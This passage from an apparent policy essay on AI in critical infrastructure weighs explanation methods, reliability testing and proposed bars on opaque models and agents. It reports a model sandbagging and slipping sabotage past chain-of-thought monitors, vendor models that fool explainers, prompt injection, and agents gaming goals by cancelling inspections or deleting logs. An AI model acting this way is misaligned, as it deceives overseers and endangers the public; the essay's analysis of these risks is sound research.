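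Explainers can also be deceived deliberately. LIME and the usual form of SHAP test a model on artificial combinations of inputs, many of which look unlike real data. Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that detect the artificial inputs and treat them differently. A dishonest vendor could do the same with the pump controller. It would run the pumps when electricity is cheap on real readings but respond only to tank levels on the explainer's test inputs, so the explanation would falsely show a controller that works to keep the tanks full. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, lists manipulation and failed sanity checks among the common faults of these methods, and notes that an attacker can produce an arbitrary map while barely changing the prediction. A law that let vendors explain their own products would have to address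 this kind of manipulation.

The most general criticism applies even when everyone acts in good faith. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can predict from attribution scores what would happen if an input changed. It studies methods that are both complete and linear, which designers usually consider desirable. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is *linear* if, for a model that adds up separate effects, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slope along a path from a reference input to the real one.

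In the simplest case, a controller has one input, the tank level, and sets the pressure to 4.8 bar when its average setting is 4 bar. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its score to equal the whole difference, +0.8. The score is the same whether the controller would raise the pressure further or lower it if the tank were slightly fuller, so someone who sees only the score cannot tell which kind of controller is in the plant.

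Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem persists with any number of inputs, provided that the models can take shapes as varied as ordinary neural networks can. They treated the user's inference as a test with a *sensitivity* (how reliably it detects a behaviour the model has) and a *specificity* (how reliably it rules out a behaviour the model lacks). For any test that uses only complete and linear scores, the specificity is at most 1 minus the sensitivity, which a coin toss can match. The theorem is about the worst case over all the models the user has not ruled out, and it does not apply if, say, the model is known to be linear.

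They therefore tested real networks as well. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then varied one input at a time within 10% of its range to see how the network actually responded. They used the scores to predict whether increasing an input would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and methods based on the model's slope at a single point sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did noticeably better than guessing on the images.

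These methods still have some uses despite these results. SHAP divides credit by a definite rule, and LIME did reveal the faulty text classifier. But a high score for tank level does not establish that the pressure would have been lower with a fuller tank, which is the conclusion an engineer wants to draw after a burst main.

More recent researchers have mostly accepted this criticism. Drawing on 105 works, Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions. They argue that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each method meets different mathematical requirements. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes scores also reports the assumptions behind them. The checklist would let a utility's engineer find out whether the scores for her sensors were marginal or conditional, but it would not let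 her predict anything new from them.

*The Black Box Problem* (2025), a review of AI in critical infrastructure that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that current explanation methods are too unstable to guarantee safety. It recommends strict limits on autonomous, opaque AI in high-consequence roles. Its criticism of LIME and SHAP relies on earlier studies. It also notes that a nuclear reactor operator might have no time to check the sensor readings behind a recommendation. In that situation, even a faithful explanation is of little use. A bad explanation may also do harm. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel cite work on a "white box paradox", in which an explanation increases people's trust in a wrong recommendation.

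### Asking what would have changed the output

An engineer can run the controller with different readings, such as a fuller tank, to see what it would do. Counterfactual explanations use this to identify a change in the readings that would have changed the output. For the 3.10 incident, one might be that the controller would have left the set-point at 4 bar if the tank had been 70% full instead of 55%. Software finds such an explanation by searching for the input closest to the original that produces a chosen output, usually with a preference for changing few readings. Anyone with a copy of the controller can then enter the altered reading and confirm the result.

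This makes a counterfactual easier to trust than a score, but one output usually has many counterfactuals. A fuller tank might have kept the pressure at 4 bar, but so might cheaper electricity after six o'clock, and the software's measure of "nearest" determines which of them the engineer sees. The altered input may also be impossible, for example if it changes only one of two sensors that always agree. Finally, changing a reading in the software is different from changing the plant, because typing 70% leaves every other reading as it was, whereas filling the tank would also have altered flows and pressures across the network.

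Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a systematic version of the same idea, in which the user states the question precisely and then runs the model until the answer is reliable. They calculated how many runs this takes for a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs do. Suppose a user wants to know whether varying ten inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the user will detect such a sensitivity more than 90% of the time and never get a false alarm. By the same formula, a question about a single input needs only five runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so a question about all 40 inputs of the pump controller would need more than ten quadrillion.

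The practical lesson is to ask narrow questions, as in the small-scale tests on the learned compressor controller. A water utility could feed a copy of its pump controller the flow readings from a few thousand simulated burst mains and check whether it ever raises the pressure. The answer would cover only the simulated bursts, but the utility would know what it had tested.

### Inside the network

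Methods that vary a network's inputs examine only how its outputs change. Interpretability researchers study the network's internal activations, the numbers that its units pass to one another while it processes an input.

A common first step is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a network's activations. To find out whether the train camera's network has a signal for people, a researcher records one layer's activations on frames with and without a person on the track, then trains the probe to tell the two groups apart using only those activations. If the probe succeeds on new frames, the layer contains information about people. The braking decision may not depend on that information, though, because the network may base it on something else that usually accompanies people, such as bright clothing.

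She has to intervene to settle that. She can suppress the pattern that the probe identified, leave the other activations alone, and run the rest of the network. If the signal to brake disappears, the pattern plays a causal part in braking, at least in those frames. If nothing changes, the pattern accompanies braking without helping to cause it. This test uses the same logic as changing a sensor reading, but the change is made inside the network.

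A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by using an auxiliary network to break activations down into many components, only a few of which are active for any given input. Researchers then inspect the inputs that activate a component most strongly and give it a label, such as "overhead cable". However, the components reproduce the original activations only approximately, some have no clear meaning, and a label that fits a hundred examples may fail on the next. An accident investigator could use the method to find a cause that nobody had suspected. It is harder for a regulator to use it to show that the network contains no dangerous mechanism, because finding ten harmless components is little evidence that the thousands left unexamined are also harmless.

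### What a language model writes down

Language models appear much easier to explain, because anyone can read their chain of thought, which participants in the London roundtable wanted operators to monitor. If the switching assistant wrote "circuit 4 feeds the work area, so it must be opened and earthed first", its operator could check that against the network diagram.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer, because the model takes its own written steps as input when it produces the answer. But the text doesn't record the calculation that produces each word, so it can leave out what decided the answer or include steps that made no difference. An engineer could test for this by adding a misleading note to a work request, such as "the supervisor prefers to skip the earthing step". If the draft order changes and the written reasoning never mentions the note, the reasoning was unfaithful.

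OpenAI measures a related property called monitorability, which is whether someone who reads the chain of thought can detect misbehaviour. Incomplete reasoning can still reveal enough for this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage tasks past OpenAI's internal monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds, citing the model card, that the decline holds across most output lengths.

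OpenAI also gives reasons for less concern. Its testers had mostly instructed the model to evade the monitors. They found no sign that it hides messages in innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. This drop is less reassuring to the extent that the flags depend on the chain of thought, because a model that reveals less there would also receive fewer flags.

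The exception for simple tasks matters for infrastructure because cancelling an inspection or approving a faulty part takes the maintenance agent little reasoning. An attacker who uses prompt injection may also order the agent not to mention the attack, which is close to the adversarial condition in OpenAI's tests. A monitor that reads the chain of thought could still catch careless errors and clumsy attacks, but OpenAI concludes that developers also need other ways to audit models.

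Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become a weaker safeguard still. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, co-wrote a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more work between written words. Safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy and extend the design until no readable reasoning remained, though they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's results. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Without one, a utility that relies on written reasoning for oversight depends on a design choice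 that its supplier can reverse in the next model.

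## The argument for barring opaque AI

Explanations of opaque models are too unreliable to serve as a safeguard by themselves, and one response is to bar such models from controlling critical infrastructure at all. The safety argument for a bar has four premises:

1. A failure in critical infrastructure can be catastrophic.
2. If nobody understands a system, nobody can show that it will be safe in conditions it has not met.
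3. A system that nobody can show to be safe should not be in control.
4. Adequate systems that people do understand already exist.

The first three premises imply that opaque systems should not control critical infrastructure. The fourth concerns what the public would lose by barring them, which is little if utilities can do the same work with systems that people understand.

### Can a failure be catastrophic?

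On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about half a minute. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, records that wind and solar plants producing 355 MW around Granada disconnected at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW of generation disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed a second later by 928 MW across five provinces. Each loss pushed the voltage higher, which made more generators disconnect, and by 12:33:21 the peninsula had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. The Sun reported that the outage paralysed cities and stranded passengers on trains.

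Failures in critical infrastructure can be catastrophic, but not every system in the sector can cause a catastrophe. An overestimate from a load forecaster only wastes fuel, whereas a bad set-point from a pump controller could burst a water main. The possible harm depends on what a system's output can change and how long people have to correct it. The danger of catastrophe is therefore a reason to restrict particular functions, but a weak reason to exclude a technology from a whole industry.

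### Can anyone show safety without understanding?

Testing can build confidence in a system that nobody understands, but ruling out rare failures takes a very long time. Suppose the pump controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without such a failure is e^(−rn). After n failure-free hours, testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives the cutoff, r = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n.

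| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one installation | Time with 100 installations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per hour | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million | 34,000 years | 340 years |

These figures assume that the test conditions match real operation and that the software stays the same. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which increases the required test time from 34 years to 54. If the engineers respond by retraining the network, they have a new controller and cannot simply add its test hours to the old one's.

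Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result using a different method. If a tester with no prior opinion sees a system run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance she should give it of running for a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. A tester who needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and can test for only a thousand, must essentially believe the system is that reliable before she begins.

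A simulator running at a thousand times real speed could put the pump controller through its 34 years of testing in under two weeks. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that simulated testing in general raises doubts about the test equipment instead. If the simulator models burst mains badly, 300,000 hours of good results are little evidence of how the controller would handle a real burst.

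The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, which was Littlewood and Strigini's subject. They cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. They also rejected building such functions in hardware, because an equally complex circuit can contain equally subtle design faults. If the testing limit disqualifies the pump controller, it also disqualifies much of the ordinary software that utilities already run. The premise therefore depends on what people can learn from understanding a system that they can't learn from testing it.

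Being able to inspect the logic of simple equipment adds a great deal of assurance. A protective relay's logic fits in one sentence, and an engineer can check every case: the current stays below the threshold, exceeds it briefly, or exceeds it for longer than the delay. This gives her grounds to believe the design has no faults. Those grounds don't weaken if the relay must run for longer, because running a program doesn't add faults to it. Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for a "probability of perfection" and think assessors should make more use of it.

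Understanding also lets engineers extend a test result to cases they did not test. Suppose an engineer can show from a controller's equations that it never raises the set-point when only the pressure in the main rises. If the set-point is 4 bar or less at one pressure reading, she knows it will be 4 bar or less at every higher reading. With an unconstrained network, she knows only about the reading she tried. Partial understanding is enough, since developers can build this property into a network that remains opaque in other ways.

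A third benefit is that developers can more easily correct a system after it fails. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for testing AI, argues that developers cannot repair a neural network as they repair ordinary code. A test may reveal a wrong output, but developers cannot tell where in the network the calculation went wrong, so they cannot adjust the weights to remove that error alone.

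It is hard to quantify how much confidence all this justifies. Even if a development method has produced ten ultra-reliable products out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for someone with no prior opinion, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives the eleventh only an 11 in 12 chance of being ultra-reliable. Mathematical proofs can contain mistakes, and they apply to a description of the system, which may differ from the plant. Littlewood and Strigini complained in a 2011 article that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

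The claim that safety requires understanding is too strong as worded, because people can sometimes prove things about a system they do not understand. Software can prove that a small network's output stays within a limit across a whole range of inputs, and the water plant's fixed pressure limits hold whatever the network does. Neither technique helps much with the train camera, because nobody can write "a person is on the track" as a limit on pixel values. The claim is strongest where engineers cannot define safe behaviour by something they can measure independently of the model.

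### Should a system that nobody can show to be safe be in control?

People cannot choose a different water network if they distrust the local one, so it seems fair that the utility should have to prove its equipment safe. If the proof falls short, Littlewood and Strigini wrote, society can deploy the system with limited confidence, decline to deploy it, or openly accept a less demanding requirement. They considered the last choice a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and said engineers should not disguise it by claiming more than their evidence supports.

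Taken literally, though, the premise would require shutting down much of what runs today. Littlewood and Strigini mention a computer for urban trains that must fail less than once in 10¹² hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 340 million years. Nobody has proved that human operators are this reliable either. A replacement can also reduce risk without being very reliable if the people or machines it replaces fail often. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgical robots, which might make some operations safer even if they were only moderately dependable.

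A more defensible version of the premise is that an opaque system should not take control unless the evidence for its safety is at least as good as that for the best available alternative, and that the standard of evidence should rise with the possible harm. But the argument then depends on what the alternatives can do.

### Are there adequate alternatives?

The best-known case for the alternatives comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She calls it a myth that models must become less accurate as they become easier to understand. Her theoretical argument concerns the "Rashomon set", which contains every model that predicts a given dataset nearly as well as the best one. If L(f) is the error of a model f and L* is the lowest error any model achieves, the set consists of all f for which

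L(f) ≤ L* + ε

where ε is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point. Finite data rarely single out one model, so the set may be large and varied, and a large, varied set probably includes something simple. Rudin offers this as a suspicion, supported by the fact that very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. It gives a reason to look for a simple model and no guarantee of finding one.

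Finding it is a hard computing problem. One of the methods she describes searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, the method keeps a rule only if it reduces error by at least one percentage point. Given criminal records from a Florida county, it took less than a minute to find a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences. The list predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 inputs.

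Under the same formula, the search can omit rules for rare emergencies, which is a hazard for infrastructure. Suppose one hour in a thousand of a water plant's records involves a burst main. A rule that handled bursts perfectly could reduce error by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the search would leave it out. Engineers can give those hours more weight or add the rule by hand, but only if they have thought of it. A simple model can therefore match a complex one on average error and still be worse in the emergencies that matter most. A complex model can have the same flaw, and the omission is harder to see.

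Rudin's evidence includes one infrastructure project, an effort to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text repair tickets and accounting records of cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But because the researchers could see how their models worked, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the records had arisen. After they corrected these and retrained, the most accurate models they found were sparse, with few inputs. This is good evidence that understanding a model can improve accuracy. However, the models predicted failures and did not operate equipment, and the study dates from 2010, before deep learning became dominant.

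Using few inputs can also directly reduce how often a system relies on bad data. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of the entries for COMPAS, more than half of the forms will contain an error. If each of the pump controller's 40 readings is independently wrong 1% of the time, about a third of its decisions will use at least one bad reading. With five readings, about 5% will. But extra readings may help a well-designed system detect a false one.

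In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to tabular data, such as a spreadsheet of measurements. She argues that simple models do as well as deep learning on such data when the outcome is uncertain, but that raw data, such as images and speech, benefit from very complex models. Her main tabular example is a 2018 competition to predict loan defaults, in which the organisers told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Researchers later built models for the same data that were as accurate as deep learning and small enough to fit on an index card.

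The load forecaster resembles these cases. Its inputs are mostly numbers in a table and tomorrow's demand is uncertain, so an additive model might do nearly as well. Such a model sums separate curves for temperature, hour and other inputs. But the forecaster only advises, so a bar on opaque *control* would not apply to it.

For images, Rudin proposes a partly interpretable network that compares patches of a picture with typical patches from its training data. A camera system of this kind on a train could show that the train braked because one area of the image resembled the legs of a person in a stored photograph. In tests on birds, such networks were about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from. The comparison is part of the network's calculation, so it avoids the faithfulness problem of post-hoc methods. However, the network learns its own measure of resemblance, so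 an engineer can see which patches matched without knowing why the network rated them as similar.

Rudin counts language generation among the tasks that benefit from very complex models, and she offers no interpretable substitute. Her proposed rule allows an exception where people can easily check the result. The switching assistant might qualify if the operator can check a draft that easily. Instead of a language model, a utility might also use software that assembles switching orders from the network diagram and fixed rules.

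The case for interpretable models is harder to judge in control, since Rudin's examples come from prediction and classification. The Rashomon argument relies partly on a shortage of data, but developers can train a pump controller on large amounts of simulated operation. The argument also concerns single predictions, whereas a controller's choice now changes the tank levels it will face in an hour. Still, a plant can usually meet the day's demand with many different pumping schedules, several of them simple and nearly as cheap as the best. It would be useful to test the learned controller and a conventional scheme on the same simulated network, with fires, bursts and broken sensors, and record the worst outcomes as well as the energy cost.

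The rule she discusses is also milder than a general bar. It would forbid organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. For infrastructure, the weaker rule has the advantage that it would produce the missing comparisons between the two kinds of model.

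### Is tested accuracy enough?

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, rejects the general demand that people understand how an AI system works. Writing about medicine in 2019, he argued that where people know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that the theory was false. London thinks that if an opaque model diagnoses disease more accurately than a simple one, a blanket preference for the simple one will lead to more deaths.

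He would have regulators approve each opaque model only for the specific task on which its developers have proved its accuracy, test it against current practice, find the conditions in which it fails, and keep checking it in use. One of his examples is a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The rating was correct because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care, but it would have been disastrous as a guide to who needed care. A pump controller trained on records from a plant where operators always responded to pressure alarms could go wrong in the same way. It might learn that alarms are harmless, which would stop being true once it replaced the operators.

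London himself contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where people know the relevant causes well enough to predict how a bridge will behave and to explain each design decision. Much of infrastructure is more like structural engineering than medicine. Engineers have reliable equations for the flow of water in pipes and current in lines, so accepting opaque AI there would mean giving up explanations they already have. They know less about how customers will behave tomorrow or how a corroded pipe will respond to a surge.

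The supply of test cases matters even more. The load forecaster makes a forecast every day, and its owner learns the right answer the next day. After three years, she has about a thousand results to compare with any rival's. London's approach suits the load forecaster very well. But nobody can test the pump controller on a thousand burst mains or use a second national grid as a control group. For rare disasters, the 3/n limit therefore restricts how far anyone can provide the proof of accuracy that London demands.

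*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but no equally strong case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Applied to infrastructure, this distinction would separate a forecast that someone reviews from a controller that acts by itself in situations too rare to test.

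### Disasters without opaque AI

Opponents of a bar can also point to disasters in which every component followed rules that people had written and could read. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. According to the joint US–Canadian task force that investigated, alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working early in the afternoon, and the operators did not notice for more than an hour. During that time, high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had not trimmed. A timing fault in the software allowed two processes to change the same data at once. Its maker, General Electric, said the program had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing. By the 3/n rule, that record would have supported a claim of less than about one such failure per million hours.

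Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Official investigations in Indonesia and the United States traced both crashes partly to software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and counteract it within seconds. But the manuals given to the first crew did not describe the software, so although it followed a simple rule, it was as opaque to those pilots as a neural network.

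The Iberian blackout of 2025 had no single cause. ENTSO-E traces it largely to the control of reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Many renewable plants in Spain followed a fixed rule that kept their reactive power in constant proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose. When they reduced output, they also absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further. Operators could also absorb reactive power with shunt reactors, but they had to connect them by hand. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and operators had no time to connect the rest. Many generators also had protection settings that departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid.

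Each of these rules was easy to understand, but their combined effect was not. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, coordination calculations that morning had rated the grid secure against the loss of any single component. Automatic disconnection of customers began but could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind.

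These cases show that an understandable system can still be unsafe. They also count against the strict version of the third premise, since these systems were in control although nobody had shown them to be safe under all conditions. They do not refute the argument for a bar, which depends on understanding being necessary for safety, not sufficient. Nor do they suggest that opaque systems would have done better. Almost all controls now in service are conventional, so almost all failures will involve conventional controls, regardless of which kind fails more often.

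Understandable systems are also somewhat easier to correct after a failure. General Electric's engineers took weeks to find the fault, but they could then correct it. Boeing changed its software to compare two sensors. In the Iberian case, ENTSO-E's panel could list the settings and rules that needed to change, and it says the necessary technology already exists. If thousands of generators had used separately trained neural networks to control their voltage, investigators could still have logged what each one did, but they would have had far more trouble deciding what to change.

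### Accountability without the safety argument

Some critics would object to an opaque controller even if it were perfectly safe. They think that people harmed by a decision are owed reasons, and that somebody must answer for it. Rudin complains that a company can profit from a complicated model without bearing responsibility for its individual predictions. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed ratings from the air-quality company BreezoMeter that listed the air as ideal for outdoor activity when other models indicated it was dangerously polluted. BreezoMeter's model was proprietary, and Rudin says the public will never learn what went wrong.

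Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel discuss a related "accountability gap", in which nobody can tell whether a failure came from the data, the algorithm or something outside the system. After the pressure rise in the water plant, the vendor could blame a faulty sensor, the utility could blame the network, and a court might have no way to tell who was right.

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel suggest strict liability as one remedy. The developer would pay for harm its system caused, whether or not anyone could explain the failure, and would therefore have a reason to test thoroughly. A court can decide who pays without knowing why a network chose 4.8 bar, as long as the logs show that it did. But accountability may also mean giving the people harmed an explanation, which compensation does not provide. And money may be a poor remedy for a blackout that harms millions of people at once.

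How much an explanation matters depends on the decision. Few people would feel wronged by an unexplained pressure setting that caused no harm. But when software decides which districts lose power first in a shortage, or which hospital waits longest for reconnection, those who fare worst can reasonably ask why. Such choices distribute hardship among people, as parole decisions do. For these decisions, the accountability argument supports a published rule for setting priorities, even if the utility applies that rule to forecasts from an opaque model.

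Some systems are opaque because they are secret rather than because they are complex. Experts designed COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company disclosed it. A judge who wants to know why COMPAS gave a prisoner a high score needs access to a trade secret, which a ban on neural networks would not provide.

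## AI agents and the argument for barring them

The argument for barring AI agents concerns what a system may do by itself, however well people understand it. A law that admitted only interpretable models would therefore not settle the dispute about autonomy. Suppose a language-model agent schedules inspections and orders parts from a utility's office network, and an engineer can follow every decision it makes. The agent could still cancel the inspection of a cracked valve before she had read its reasons.

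### What counts as an agent

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives a detailed official definition of agentic AI. The guidance deals mainly with agents built on language models. When the US National Security Agency announced its release on 30 April, it said that a person typically checks the output of earlier generative AI, whereas developers design agents to operate autonomously (NSA, 2026).

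Under the definition, an agentic system consists of one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. Developers equip the model with tools (for example, software that can place an order), outside data sources, a memory and a planning procedure. Unlike an ordinary language model, the resulting system accomplishes underspecified objectives, acts autonomously, directs its behaviour towards a goal and makes long-term plans.

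An objective is underspecified if it leaves open what has to happen. "Trip if the current stays above 800 amperes for 0.3 seconds" is fully specified because it gives an exact condition and action, while "keep the pumps in good repair" leaves almost every decision to the agent. Given that second instruction, the maintenance agent might look up overdue inspections, find that a seal is out of stock, order one and book a crew for the day after delivery. It might also start other agents, which the guidance calls sub-agents, to handle parts of the job.

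"Autonomously" is the least precise word in the definition, because people use it for three different abilities. A system may act without approval. It may choose the means to a goal that someone has given it. Or it may choose sub-goals, deciding for itself what else has to happen first. The six example systems have these abilities in different combinations:

| System | Acts without approval | Chooses the means | Chooses sub-goals |
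|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Yes, within about a tenth of a second | No, it can only trip the breaker | No |
| Load forecaster | No | No | No |
| Pump controller | Yes, every few minutes | Within limits: any set-point from 3 to 5 bar | Hardly: it may learn to fill a tank before prices rise |
| Train camera | Only on a driverless line | No, it can only sound an alarm or brake | No |
| Switching assistant | No | On paper: it drafts the steps and their order | On paper: it works out which circuits the crew needs isolated |
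| Maintenance agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The relay is fully automatic, but it is not an agent, because it uses no AI model and engineers set both its trigger and its action in advance. The switching assistant is not an agent either, because it drafts steps but does not carry them out.

The pump controller is a borderline case. It acts without approval and pursues a measurable goal, and filling a tank ahead of a price rise looks something like a plan. But its objective is specified as a number in its reward, and it can act only through a set-point. The agencies' definition mentions language models as one example of the AI model an agent relies on, so it does not clearly exclude the controller. A statute that prohibited "autonomous" systems without specifying which ability that meant could cover the relay. A statute that prohibited only systems that choose their own sub-goals and act on them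 would cover the maintenance agent but probably not the pump controller or the driverless train.

### The argument for a bar

Supporters of barring agents can argue that a utility should connect a system to critical infrastructure only if someone can put a limit on the harm the system could do. They say nobody can do this for an agent, because people cannot list its possible actions in advance, its errors accumulate over many steps, hidden instructions can redirect it, its access rights tend to grow, and copies of it can fail together.

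Engineers can consider every action the pump controller could take. If it adjusts the pressure in steps of 0.1 bar between 3 and 5 bar, it has 21 possible set-points. The maintenance agent can write messages, so its possible actions are practically unlimited. It might send a message that nobody thought to forbid, such as one telling a contractor that a live pipe is safe to open. An employee with an email account has just as many options, but utilities rely on her training, common sense and fear of dismissal to keep her from using the harmful ones. They have less reason to rely on the equivalents in a machine.

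The claim about errors rests on simple arithmetic. If each step has an independent chance p of going wrong, an agent completes n steps without an error with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance of error per step, the agent completes 20 steps correctly 82% of the time and 100 steps only 37% of the time. Reducing the chance of error to 0.1% raises the figure for 100 steps to 90%. The formula assumes that nothing corrects an error, so it understates the success rate for many tasks. When a command fails, the software usually returns an error message, and the agent can try again. But an order for the wrong part may go through without an error message. The guidance also describes a case in which one agent invents an output when part of the system fails, and other agents accept it as true, which leads to further errors.

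Hidden instructions are a more serious problem because an attacker chooses the input, so good average performance offers little reassurance. If each malicious document independently had a 1% chance of redirecting the maintenance agent, an attacker who sent 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In the agencies' example, a phishing email causes an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. Tools give attackers another route, since a compromised tool can send instructions back to the model. A relay does not have this weakness, because even falsified readings can only make it trip or stay closed.

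Organisations widen an agent's access because narrow permissions are inconvenient. The guidance describes an organisation that uses an agent for purchasing. To avoid delays, managers give it broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and review its permissions only at installation. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account carried out every action. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The problem is also common in software without AI, so the example supports strict control of permissions at least as much as a bar on agents.

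Infrastructure engineers worry in particular about failures with a common cause, because backup arrangements assume that components fail separately. Suppose a supplier sends ten utilities a faulty maintenance bulletin, and each utility's agent has an independent 1% chance of acting on it. All ten would act on it about once in 10²⁰ cases. If the ten agents ran the same model with the same instructions, the chance that all ten would act on it could approach 1%. Randomness in the model's output would lower that chance somewhat, but probably not to anywhere near 1 in 10²⁰.

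Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and all of them depend on the claim that nothing outside the agent limits the harm. At the water plant, the fixed pressure limits restrict the harm any controller can do. The argument is much stronger against the maintenance agent, because nobody has an equally simple way to reject harmful messages and schedule changes.

### The agencies' advice

The six agencies sort the risks of agents into five classes. The right-hand column below applies each class to the maintenance agent.

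| Risk class | What it covers | A possible case at a utility |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Excessive access, stolen credentials, impersonation | An account meant for ordering parts can also alter inspection records |
| Design and configuration | Unvetted components, outdated permission checks, poor separation between systems | The utility withdraws a permission at noon, but the agent relies on a check from that morning |
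| Behaviour | Shortcuts, misread instructions, deception, manipulation by attackers | Told to reduce the number of overdue inspections, the agent cancels them |
| Structural | Faults that spread among agents, tools and outside components | One agent's wrong part number enters the orders and schedules of several others |
| Accountability | Actions that nobody can trace to a cause | Several agents handled a work order, and the logs do not show why one of them closed it |

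Cancelling overdue inspections is an instance of specification gaming, in which a system achieves its stated goal in a way that defeats the purpose. The guidance gives the example of an agent that has to maximise a server's uptime and disables security updates because they require restarts. In another example, a malicious employee asks an agent that installs software patches to apply one and "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow that. People were partly at fault, because they gave the agent write access to the whole file system and let employees outside the privileged IT group instruct it.

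The agencies advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, the limit to low-risk tasks would exclude most of the work in a control room. Yet the agencies also observe that agents already support mission-critical work, and for high-stakes actions they recommend agreement among several agents plus a person's approval. They therefore seem to expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. The guidance is advisory and concentrates on IT. For governance in OT, the agencies refer readers to CISA's earlier principles.

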